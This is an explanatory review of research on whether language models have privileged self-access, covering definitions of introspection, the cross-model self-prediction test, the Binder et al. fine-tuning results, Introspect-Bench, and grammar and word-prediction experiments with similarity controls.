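# Negative results for privileged self-access in language models

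## What privileged self-access is and how it is tested

Privileged self-access is a way for a system to learn about itself that outside observers lack or cannot use as reliably. Most philosophers think humans have it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a person knows whether she is hungry without watching herself, while everyone else has to rely on her face, what she says or a physiological measurement. It is an open question whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have anything similar. Concretely, the question is whether a model's statement about how it would answer carries more information than another model's guess.

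Privileged self-access matters to anyone who hopes to learn about a model by asking it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) note in *Strangers to Themselves* that developers can observe a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will encounter once people use it. Developers could ask the model what it would do in the rest, but its answers are useful only if they concern that model in particular. If another model could have predicted its behavior equally well, the developer may have learned only about AI systems in general.

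### Inside a language model

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. It generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The sampling temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens.

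A language model turns input text into output probabilities by computing internal activations, which are long lists of numbers, layer by layer. These activations are the closest thing a model has to private states, although anyone with a copy of the model can read them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when it answers questions about itself.

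Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. In this field, the examples often record how some model has behaved, and the aim is to teach a model to predict that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that the training can also change the behaviour, so experimenters have to measure it again afterwards.

### From human minds to models

The usual source for the philosophical notion is Alston's *Varieties of Privileged Access* (1971). Alston began from the common view that a person's knowledge of her own thoughts and feelings is superior to anyone else's, and asked what "superior" could mean. Earlier writers had conflated several claims. A person might be infallible about her own mental states, so that she could not hold a false belief about them. She might be omniscient about them, so that she knew about all of them. Her beliefs about them might leave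 no room for reasonable doubt, or, more weakly, nobody else might ever be able to show that she was wrong.

Alston saw strong reasons to reject all of these claims as applied to desires and beliefs. His example is a mother who keeps her daughter out of society because she fears a rival, and who sincerely says that she only wants to protect the girl. Her friends may well understand her motives better than she does. But every version of the thesis he gave includes the condition that no one else stands in the same relation to the person's states. In his general formula, a person has privileged access if her position is "favorable in a way no one else's position is". Privileged access is comparative, so someone could have it despite being wrong about herself fairly often, provided that others were in a worse position, and could lack it despite nearly always being right.

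The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides privileged self-access into two claims: self-knowledge is especially secure, and people sometimes reach it by a method that only they can use. Not everyone accepts these claims. Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that knowing oneself differs from knowing others at most in degree, because each person is always around to observe her own behaviour. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that people choosing among identical products explained their preference by quality, when only the products' position on display differed. Ryle's suggestion is especially relevant to language models, since a model might describe itself well simply from having seen a lot of ordinary evidence about itself or systems like it. An observer with the same evidence would then do as well.

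No one can copy a person and run the copy again, or read off every state of her brain, but an experimenter who has a model's files can do both with the model. Nothing in the model is hidden in principle, so anyone testing for privileged access has to stipulate what the outside observer may use. Aoki and colleagues limit the observer to text. By their definition, a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, while an observer who knows only the model's input and output cannot.

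Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set the limit by the amount of computation instead. The model's way of learning about itself must be more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge. Some such limit is needed because an observer with unlimited computing power and a copy of the model could work out anything the model could. They also explain why a report can be true and depend on the state it describes without showing privileged self-access. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly says he has a fever. His fever caused the reading and the reading caused his statement, but a bystander could have learned the same thing by reading the thermometer.

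Two definitions of introspection build on this idea. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) proposed the behavioural definition in *Looking Inward*. Under it, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data and the same question, does not. Lindsey (2026) adopts the metacognitive definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It requires the report to come from an internal state that represents another of the model's internal states, for example a representation of having a thought about love rather than just an impulse to say "love". Researchers disagree about which of these should be called introspection, but tests of privileged access are useful under both definitions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), who require the more demanding kind of introspection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, treat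 privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for it.

### The cross-model test

The behavioural definition translates almost directly into an experiment with a model under study, A, and an outside observer, B, which in the simplest case is another model.

1. Fix a fact about A that varies from item to item, such as which of two options A picks in each of 1,000 questions.
2. Measure the fact directly, by putting the questions to A and recording its choices.
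3. In fresh conversations, show A each question and ask which option it would pick. These answers are A's reports, and the exercise is self-prediction.
4. Give B the same questions and the same information, and ask which option A would pick. This is cross-prediction.
5. Score both sets of answers against the recorded choices. The amount by which A does better than B is A's self-advantage.

Suppose that A's reports match its recorded choices on 750 questions, or 75%. Random guessing would give 50%, so on its own the figure looks like decent self-knowledge. Now suppose that B correctly predicts A's choices on 760 questions, or 76%. The self-advantage is minus one percentage point. B has no access to A's internals, so reaching 75% does not require such access.

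B could predict A's choices in several ways without special access to A. It may know how AI systems usually respond to such questions. It may report what it would choose itself, which will often be right because developers train their models on much the same text. Or it may rely on a general tendency. If A picks the first option 70% of the time, always predicting the first option will be right 70% of the time. A could predict its own choices in the same ways, so its 75% accuracy alone cannot rule out that it is treating itself as one more AI system.

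A null result can mean that there is no self-advantage or that the test was not sensitive enough to find one. In the example, with 1,000 questions and the two scores treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus five points to plus three, so the data are consistent with a true advantage of two points.

Agreement between the models makes the test even less sensitive. Suppose that A and B make the same choice on 800 of 1,000 questions and predict A equally well there, and that on the other 200 A predicts itself correctly 60% of the time while B manages 40%. A's advantage is 20 points on the questions where the models disagree but only four points over the whole set, about the size of the margin of error. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Masked by Consensus*, so they also score separately the questions that one model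 gets right and the other gets wrong.

The test can also err the other way and show a self-advantage where there is no privileged access. B may predict A poorly because it is too weak to follow the task or too unlike A to guess well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) explain the problem of similarity in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. If A's reports reflect the general habits of models like A, they will match a model's behaviour better the more that model resembles A. They will therefore match A's own behaviour best, and self-prediction will beat cross-prediction without any inner access. To control for this, they measure how similar each pair of models is and test whether being the same model adds anything beyond that similarity. The most informative comparison is with a model of the same design whose training began from different random numbers.

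A may also have an advantage because it learned facts about itself in training that B never saw. To control for this, experimenters fine-tune both models on the same records of A's behaviour, making A the self-trained model and B the cross-trained model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes this as the standard test, in which any lead for the self-trained model points to something beyond the shared evidence. Similarity could still explain the lead, because A may learn more easily than B from records of A's own behaviour.

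B need not be a language model. Singh and colleagues use classifiers that receive only the input text. If such a classifier does as well as A, then A's success gives no reason to think it used its internal states. Blandfort and Pawar average the measured behaviour of other models, which captures what AI systems have in common without asking A anything. They also ask A the same question twice, once about itself and once about "capable AI agents in general". If the second answer predicts A's behaviour as well as the first, then asking A about itself has not improved the prediction.

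### Scores other than accuracy

The percentage of correct answers is a suitable measure for facts with two possible values, but many facts come in degrees, such as how often a model breaks a rule in each of 50 situations. For these, researchers use correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line match, 0 is no linear relation, and −1 is a perfect inverse. Correlation does not measure whether the reports are too high or too low overall. If the true rates are 10%, 20% and 30% and the model reports 0%, 10% and 20%, the correlation is 1, although every report is too low.

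Predictors that give a graded score to a yes-or-no fact are usually evaluated by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In Google's example of a spam filter, an AUC of 1 means the filter always scores spam above legitimate messages, and an AUC of 0.5 means it does no better than a coin toss.

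### Which facts researchers have tested

The direct measurement in step 2 is much easier for some facts than for others. Grammar is convenient to measure because a model's string probabilities, the probabilities it assigns to whole pieces of text, show which of two nearly identical sentences it favours. Song and colleagues compare those probabilities with the answers the model gives when asked which sentence is better. Sampling temperature is simpler still, since the experimenter sets it. Checking whether a model answers a question correctly takes only an answer key. To look for self-knowledge about correctness, Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve given problems, while Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on activations.

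A model's claims about its own conduct take more work to check. To measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, Blandfort and Pawar ran many such exchanges and computed a rate for each subject area. To check a claim about what caused an answer, a researcher changes a detail of the prompt and sees whether the answer changes. Claims about internal states are the hardest to check. Lindsey gets around this by adding a pattern that represents a known concept to a model's activations and then asking the model whether it notices an unusual thought, so the experimenter already knows the correct answer.

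## Predicting one's own answers: success on short outputs, failure on long ones

In October 2024, Binder and colleagues reported that language models could predict properties of their own answers better than other models could. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Much of the later work on privileged self-access either reuses their design or disputes their interpretation of the result.

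Under their two-part definition, a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data fails to. The definition rules out certain sources of the fact but doesn't specify how the model gets it. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" does not qualify, because many models could work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably does not either, since the fact is likely to be in the training data or the prompt. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" qualifies depends on the training data. If the data contained a lot of negative feedback on the model's multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from it. If not, the model may have introspected.

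The full training data of a commercial model is not available, so Binder and colleagues gave the outside observer many examples of the first model's behaviour and assumed that this was roughly equivalent. They concede that an observer's failure to predict a fact about the first model is informative but does not prove that the fact cannot be derived from the training data. They also narrowed their definition of introspection, from knowledge that originates from internal states in the preprint's abstract to privileged access to one's own behaviour in the published version.

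### Training models to predict themselves

The test asks a model hypothetical questions about its own answers. For example, a model asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" might answer "Togo". In a separate conversation, the experimenters ask what the second character of its response would be if it received that list. The correct report is "o". They check the model's report against its actual answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token.

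The questions ask about a property of the answer because a model could otherwise ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the question. Other properties include whether a number the model would give is even, whether its choice would be one of two listed options, and whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. The models could not use chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer), so they could not write "Togo" first and then read off the second letter.

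The models were trained on six datasets and tested on six others, but the properties they had to predict were the same in both. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its completions of Wikipedia sentences, then be tested on predicting the second character of its answer when asked for the next animal in a sequence. The results therefore show whether the skill carries over to new prompts, but provide little evidence about new kinds of question.

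Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. Because this training slightly changed how Llama answered, they recorded its behaviour again and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the new records. That should, if anything, favour GPT-4o, because its training examples came from exactly the model it had to predict. They then swapped the roles and repeated the procedure with other pairs that included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

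| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Self-prediction before training | Self-prediction after training | Cross-prediction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 70B) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% | 0.8 points below self-prediction |

Before training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to each type of question, and only GPT-4o did slightly better. Asking them did not bring out any self-knowledge they had. After training, Llama predicted its own answers almost 17 points better than GPT-4o predicted them, and GPT-4o predicted its own almost 13 points better than Llama predicted them. General ability cannot explain Llama's lead, because GPT-4o is the more capable model. Neither model had more evidence to learn from, since both trained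 on the same number and mix of examples.

GPT-3.5 is the exception. Its advantage of 0.8 points is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but tiny, and Binder and colleagues suspect that the model is too weak for the reasoning the task requires. Strictly speaking, the GPT-4o result does not meet their definition either, because the definition requires a stronger observer and Llama 70B is the weaker model. The relevant comparison is the one in which GPT-4o tries to predict Llama.

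Two further experiments support the result. In one, the models were trained only on their single most likely answers, not on the probabilities of the alternatives, but their predictions came to reflect those probabilities anyway. For the second character of the next animal in a sequence, self-prediction training cut the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

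In the other experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after training it to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions, and then asked it to predict its answers to new prompts on which its behaviour had changed. Averaged over the properties, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. For questions about which ethical stance it would take, the figures were 76.0% and 24.0%. GPT-4o was therefore not just repeating facts about itself that it had memorised in the earlier training. This evidence is less direct than the main comparison, because it rests on the argument that another model trained on the same answers would be unlikely to change in the same way.

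### Where the advantage disappears

All of these successes involve answers of one or a few words. On longer responses, the self-trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer. They could not predict whether a film review they were about to write would be positive, what they would name a story's main character, or how long their response would be. They also struggled with some properties of short outputs, such as the third word.

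Training models to predict their own short answers also did not reliably improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge, such as tasks that involve self-awareness or coordination with copies of themselves. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the ability they found has no practical use at present. One can find out how a model would respond to a prompt by running it. Self-prediction would be useful where that is impossible or impractical, as it is for the long and varied interactions on which it failed. Blandfort and Pawar likewise distinguish predicting a model's conduct across many contexts, which is their target, from predicting its response to a single prompt.

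### The self-simulation hypothesis

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating itself. Suppose Llama would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and someone asks for the second character of its completion. Llama's earlier layers could compute "Fuji" as they would for the original prompt, and its later layers could then extract the "u", without the model ever outputting "Fuji".

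This hypothesis would explain the self-advantage. If GPT-4o followed the same steps, it would reach its own completion, perhaps "Everest", and report a "v". Learning about Llama from 30,000 examples would only partly help it predict Llama's answers, because no set of examples covers every case. The hypothesis also explains why GPT-4o's predictions followed its altered behaviour, since an altered network would simulate the altered answer. The probability results fit too, if the model simulates the whole range of likely answers.

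It also explains the failures on long outputs. A model that may not write anything down has to compute its answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. One pass is enough to produce "Fuji". A 200-word film review takes more than 200 passes, each depending on the token produced in the one before. The model cannot fit all of these into the first few layers of one pass, so it has no simulated review to judge for tone.

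Length alone may not explain the failures on long outputs, however. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on models' activations at the end of a prompt, before the first word of the response. The probes' estimates of response length correlated strongly with the real length. The probes also beat chance at predicting which kind of animal a model would introduce when it continued a story, and which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning. So the activations contain some information about a long response before the model starts to write it.

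The models could hardly report that information. When Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of their own answers, models without instruction training gave estimates that barely correlated with the real lengths, and most instruction-trained models did only slightly better. The probes did far better than either. So a model may fail to predict its response's length because it cannot put into words what its activations already encode, rather than because the answer does not exist yet.

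This evidence is limited. The main probing experiments used models of seven or eight billion parameters, much smaller than the ones Binder and colleagues trained, and the models had no training in self-prediction. Some of what the probes learned may also come from cues in the prompt that an outside observer could use, since a request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a date. To show that the activations contain private information about a long response, the probes would have to beat a classifier that reads only the prompt, but the study's baseline for the story and multiple-choice tasks is random guessing.

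### Is self-simulation introspection?

One commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post in which Binder and colleagues summarised their paper, questioned the significance of self-simulation, proposing that fine-tuning merely teaches a model to drop the hypothetical framing. The model would treat "If you were asked for the next country in this list, what would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the next country in this list?" It would then use ordinary two-step reasoning about countries, and its prediction would match its behaviour because the same network gives the same answer twice. Another commenter compared this to fitting regression models to two halves of a dataset. Two linear regressions will resemble each other more than a linear one resembles a logistic one, but that similarity does not make linear regression introspective.

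Binder and colleagues replied that the models do badly before fine-tuning, which would be odd if the hypothetical question were only a rephrasing of the original. The sceptic answered that the untrained model takes the hypothetical seriously and gets confused, and that training teaches it a shortcut. The better reply was that the shortcut can still produce self-knowledge. People also learn about their values by imagining what they would do in a situation. Someone might learn from the trolley problem, for example, whether she cares more about consequences or rules. A model that works out that it would choose the wealth-seeking option has learned something about itself, even if it doesn't think of the question as being about itself.

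The two sides disagree less about what happens inside the model than about what to call it. Even if the sceptic is right, the test shows that Llama answers questions about Llama more reliably than GPT-4o does, which is what the behavioural definition requires, but not that Llama represents its own states. Singh and colleagues therefore accept that self-simulation would meet the condition of privileged access, but not their further condition that a report come from a representation of the model's internal states. Lindsey similarly concludes that models predict themselves better because they have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but that this does not demonstrate awareness of their own processing. Some researchers prefer to call the ability "self-modeling", according to *Internal experience machines* (2026), a reading list by a Binder paper co-author.

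Similarity remains a rival explanation too, since Llama and GPT-4o are such different models.

### A self-advantage without fine-tuning

Binder and colleagues found little sign of self-advantage in models that had received no training for the task. GPT-3.5 predicted itself worse than Llama 70B predicted it, and GPT-4 was only slightly better at predicting itself than other models were. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a different result for a newer group of models. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, contains 796 items in four tasks, and the models may not reason in writing before they answer:

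- predict a given word of one's own response, such as the second;
- predict which of two options one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length;
- identify which of several similar questions led to a given response of one's own;
- write ten clues to a secret word from which a fresh copy of the same model can guess it.

The researchers compared each model's accuracy in predicting itself with other models' accuracy in predicting it, and found that models were on average better at predicting themselves (p = 0.021). The tasks need no fine-tuning, so the result cannot come from training a model on records of its own behaviour.

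The comparison controls for less than the one in the Binder study. The outside models had no examples of the target's behaviour to learn from, so they could only guess from general knowledge or from their own habits. The target's lead over them could therefore reflect their lack of information about it. The prompts printed in the paper's appendix are all worded for a model predicting itself, with phrases such as "the word you will output", and none names another model as the one to predict. If the outside models received the same prompts, the experiment measured how well their predictions about themselves matched a different model's behaviour.

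Naphade and colleagues chose open-ended tasks on which models tend to give different answers, so that a model could not succeed by giving the standard one. This makes a self-advantage easier to detect, but it also makes similarity a stronger alternative explanation, because on such tasks a model that answers in its usual way will match itself but not other models. The word-prediction task is especially vulnerable to this, since a model can predict the first word of its response just by beginning to respond. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about properties of the response.

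The choice of observers also matters. The text describes an average over all other models, but the main figure's caption describes an average over the best-scoring ones. The results table lists an overall score of 64.2% for self-introspection beside ten rows for individual models, and does not explain how the rows relate. If the individual rows show how well each model predicts the others, five of the ten beat the self-introspection average. In that case, the advantage is over a typical observer and not over the best one, as the behavioural definition would require.

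The benchmark's ethical dilemmas seem to contradict the failures on long outputs. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed enough. They had a model reason through each dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two options. Then they asked the model, without letting it reason, for its immediate view of the dilemma and for a prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning step by step. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer to the reasoned conclusion than the immediate view was.

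A choice between two options leaves much less to predict than the content of an essay, and the prompt may largely determine it before the reasoning starts, as Dong and colleagues' probes of multiple-choice answers suggest. The finding is therefore compatible with self-simulation if the simulated part is short. However, it need not involve self-knowledge, because the instruction to anticipate a careful conclusion may simply make the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to this explanation. When the model predicted its future conclusion, its attention spread more widely over the text of the dilemma, and transplanting this pattern into the immediate-answer run reproduced 23.9% of the shift in its choice. They conjecture that the wider attention produces a broader analysis of the dilemma, much as written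 reasoning would. Asking the model what a careful reasoner in general would conclude would help to distinguish this effect from self-knowledge.

They also tested whether ordinary training can produce correct self-reports. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its answers to 500 questions with words drawn at random from a set of 50, and then asked it what its first or second word would be. Its training had included no questions about its own answers, but its predictions improved. General knowledge can't explain the improvement, because the words were random. But the result doesn't show privileged access, because an outside observer with the same training records could have learned which word went with which question just as well.

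## Grammar and word prediction: reports against string probabilities

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and colleagues looked for a self-advantage. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they controlled for the similarity between models. They did no fine-tuning, so they tested whether models have privileged self-access without special training. They chose grammar and word prediction, where a model's probabilities directly show its preference.

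### Why string probability can serve as the answer key

A language model assigns a probability to a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. One of the study's prompts contains these two sentences:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the desk.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the desk.

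The two sentences differ in one word, and the second is ungrammatical because "keys" is plural. Linguists call this a minimal pair. A model that gives the first sentence the higher probability is more likely to write it, and in this sense it prefers the grammatical version, whatever it answers when asked.

The comparison needs a pair because probability reflects much besides grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which finds the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" more probable than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People on Earth seldom write about several moons. In their analysis, every sentence expresses some message m, and there is a small probability ε that the writer makes an error in expressing it. With a few further assumptions, this gives:

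log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + a constant

If both sentences express the same message, subtracting one line from the other removes log P(m). The remainder depends on how improbable the error is, which is the part that concerns grammar. Hu and colleagues tested this analysis's predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When they pooled the English sentences instead of comparing them in pairs, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, with an AUC of at most 0.75. Within pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

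### Asking the model instead

Linguists have long studied human grammar by asking speakers whether a sentence sounds acceptable. Song and colleagues count this as introspection, since the answers reveal rules that speakers follow but cannot state. Some researchers have asked language models for similar judgments. Katzir (2023), for example, asked ChatGPT which of two English sentences was better formed, and used its answers as part of an argument that language models are poor theories of human language.

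Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether models' answers to questions about language match the probabilities they assign to words. For example, an experimenter can measure the probabilities a model assigns to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and can also quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. If the model reported its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

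Hu and Levy compared string probabilities with prompted answers in six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The four tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two last words, judging a single sentence and comparing two sentences. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave better results than asking the model. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammatical rule. They compared the probabilities to a speaker's competence, or knowledge of the language, and the prompted answers to performance, which can fall short of that knowledge for other reasons. They acknowledged that they had tested only a small class of models,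 with three kinds of prompt and no worked examples.

All of these comparisons were within a single model, so they could not measure a self-advantage. Song and colleagues added the outside observers.

### The Direct score and the Meta score

For each minimal pair, Song and colleagues computed two numbers per model. The Direct score is the difference in log probability between the two sentences:

Direct = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

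A positive score means that the model finds S1 more probable, and a larger score means a stronger preference.

The Meta score measures the same preference through questions. A typical prompt shows both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, asks which is the better English sentence and ends with "My answer is". The experimenters then read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. Because models tend to favour one position, they asked every question twice, with the sentences in both orders, and averaged:

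Meta = ½ [(log P("1") − log P("2")) with S1 listed first + (log P("2") − log P("1")) with S1 listed second]

Suppose that with S1 listed first, a model gives "1" a probability of 0.7 and "2" a probability of 0.2, so the first bracket is about 1.25. With the order reversed, it gives "1" a probability of 0.5 and "2" a probability of 0.4, so the second bracket is about −0.22. The model favoured "1" both times. Averaging the two brackets cancels that bias and gives about 0.51, a mild preference for S1.

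Song and colleagues used eight prompts of this kind. Five present both sentences, and three ask about each sentence separately and score the difference between the two answers. Only three of the eight ask about the model, for example "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" The other five ask which sentence is better, grammatical or acceptable, and anyone who knows English can answer those without considering how the model behaves. The main analysis averages over all eight. If a model had a self-advantage of .05 on the three questions about itself and none on the others, the average would be less than .02.

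### The test and its similarity control

Song and colleagues tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used only models with open weights, because the scores require probabilities that most companies no longer disclose. Of the 1,048 minimal pairs, 670 came from BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs, and 378 came from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*.

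They then measured how well model A's Meta scores correlated with model B's Direct scores across sentence pairs. They did this for every choice of A and B, including pairing each model with itself.

Song and colleagues controlled for similarity with two measures. The first ranks five relationships between models: the model itself; a seed variant, which is the same model trained with different random choices; the base or instruction-trained version of the same model; another member of the same family; and an unrelated model. The second is the correlation between the two models' Direct scores, which involves no questions. Their criterion for introspection is a boost beyond what similarity predicts when A and B are the same model.

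### Results for grammar

Every model beat chance with both methods, so the models could follow the questions. Models below 70 billion parameters did better by probability, and larger ones did better when asked. But the two methods agreed poorly on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. High accuracy can make this hard to see, because two accurate methods agree on most pairs even if their errors are independent. If each method picks the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs, independent errors would give agreement on 82% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean agreement on 86.5%.

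To test for introspection, Song and colleagues kept only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest, because agreement between models masks a self-advantage. On these pairs, no correlation between Meta and Direct scores exceeded .25, even within a single model. The correlations are low partly because of this selection. Over all 1,048 pairs, the average within-model correlation implied by the regression coefficients is about .38.

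A model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of its seed variants, its base or instruction-trained counterpart and its family members. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by about .03. The main regression predicted this correlation from both measures of similarity together, with the model itself as the baseline. If models introspect, the coefficients for the other four relationships should be negative, because a model's answers should match any other model's probabilities less well than the similarity between the two models predicts.

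| Test items | Similarity of Direct scores | Seed variant | Base or instruct version | Same family | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 pairs | .103* | .004 | .020 | .052* | .050* |
| Grammar, all 1,048 pairs | .200* | −.017 | .026 | .040* | .050* |
| Wikipedia | .396* | .012 | .007 | .048* | .048* |
| News | .834* | .013 | .006 | .055* | .070* |
| Nonsense sentences | .491* | .012 | .015 | .065* | .079* |
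| Random words | .561* | .020 | .002 | .065* | .089* |

Asterisks mark coefficients that differ significantly from zero, and the last four rows belong to the word-prediction experiment described below. None of the significant coefficients is negative. After accounting for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected, which is the opposite of a self-advantage.

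The OLMo models allowed a finer check because their developers had trained several copies on the same data in different random orders. Comparing a model with itself rather than with another OLMo model changed the correlation by between −.011 and +.008 across the six sets of items, and none of these changes was significant.

Song and colleagues also repeated the main regression with only the models of 70 billion parameters or more. On the 294 pairs, the grammar coefficients for same-family and unrelated models were −.021 and −.015. They were negative, as expected if models introspect, but neither was significant. On the Wikipedia items, the coefficients were positive and significant, at .073 and .104. Only about eight of the models are that large, so this check could not have detected a small effect.

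### Word prediction

Judging grammar may require an unusually sophisticated kind of self-knowledge, so Song and colleagues also tested word prediction, which is closer to what language models do all the time. They gave the models the beginning of a sentence and two possible last words that are about equally frequent in English. The Direct score was the difference between the two words' log probabilities. The Meta score came from the models' answers to questions such as which word is the better continuation, or which one the model is more likely to produce.

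There were four sets of 1,000 items each:

- sentences from major Wikipedia articles, which the models had probably seen in training, such as one in which Van Gogh declares his love and proposes "marriage" or "fielder";
- sentences from news stories published after most of the models' training data ended;
- nonsense sentences, made by replacing each word of a news sentence with another of the same part of speech;
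- sequences of random words.

Items in the first two sets have a correct answer, which nearly every model found with either method. This shared accuracy makes all the scores similar and leaves little room for a self-advantage. The last two sets avoid this problem because neither word is correct. If a model's answer about a string such as "ani division good allay tolerant spite despite" predicts its own preference between "stark" and "crusader", shared knowledge of the right answer cannot be the reason.

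In all four sets, models matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. The regressions showed the same pattern as for grammar.

### What a faithful but noisy report would look like

A short calculation, not in Song and colleagues' paper, shows how large a boost beyond similarity to expect from a model that consults its own probabilities.

Suppose that A's answers are a noisy readout of its own probabilities, and that the noise has nothing to do with B. If all the scores have mean 0 and variance 1, then on every item

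Meta_A = r × Direct_A + noise

where r is the correlation between A's answers and A's own probabilities. To find the correlation between A's answers and B's probabilities, multiply both sides by Direct_B and average over the items. The noise term averages to zero. The average of Direct_A × Direct_B is the similarity s between the two models. So

correlation of Meta_A with Direct_B = r × s

If r is .20, an observer with a similarity of .95 would score .19, and one with a similarity of .50 would score .10. All the observers lie on a straight line through zero, with A at the end, where s is 1. A regression that controls for similarity would show no extra boost for A, even though A, by construction, uses its own probabilities on every item. A boost would appear only if A's answers tracked what is unique to its probabilities better than what they share with other models' probabilities. The criterion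 is therefore stricter than privileged self-access requires, and the absence of a boost does not rule out such access.

The calculation also shows that comparisons between near twins are less informative than they seem. A seed variant is so similar to the original model that the test has almost no difference to detect. With r at .20 and similarity at .95, the true advantage is .01, while the sampling error of that difference is about .018 for one pair of models and 294 items. Averaging over several twins and prompts reduces the error somewhat, but we would expect roughly the null result found among the OLMo models whether or not they could read their own probabilities.

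Comparing dissimilar models is more informative. If A's answers come from general knowledge of English, they should match the probabilities of any equally capable model equally well, even one very different from A, because B's probabilities reflect that knowledge about as well as A's do. If A's answers are a noisy readout of its own probabilities, their match with B's probabilities should shrink in proportion to the similarity between the two models.

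The grammar coefficients favour general knowledge over a noisy readout. The regression on the 294 pairs has an intercept of .032, so a model's average correlation with itself is .032 + .103 = .135. For an unrelated model with a similarity of .50, the regression predicts .032 + .050 + .051 = .133, which is almost the same. A noisy readout would give half of .135, or about .07. The actual unrelated pairs were probably less similar than .50. Their correlations averaged about .03 below those of the self pairs, which implies an average similarity of roughly .2 under these coefficients. At that similarity, a noisy readout predicts a correlation of about .03, but the observed average was about .105.

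The results from unrelated models in the grammar experiment are evidence against a pure readout, but a model could still rely mostly on general knowledge of English and a little on its own probabilities. Such a mixture could produce the .03 gap between self pairs and unrelated pairs. The gap could also arise because a model's answers and its probabilities come from the same training text, in which case a related model should show much of the same advantage.

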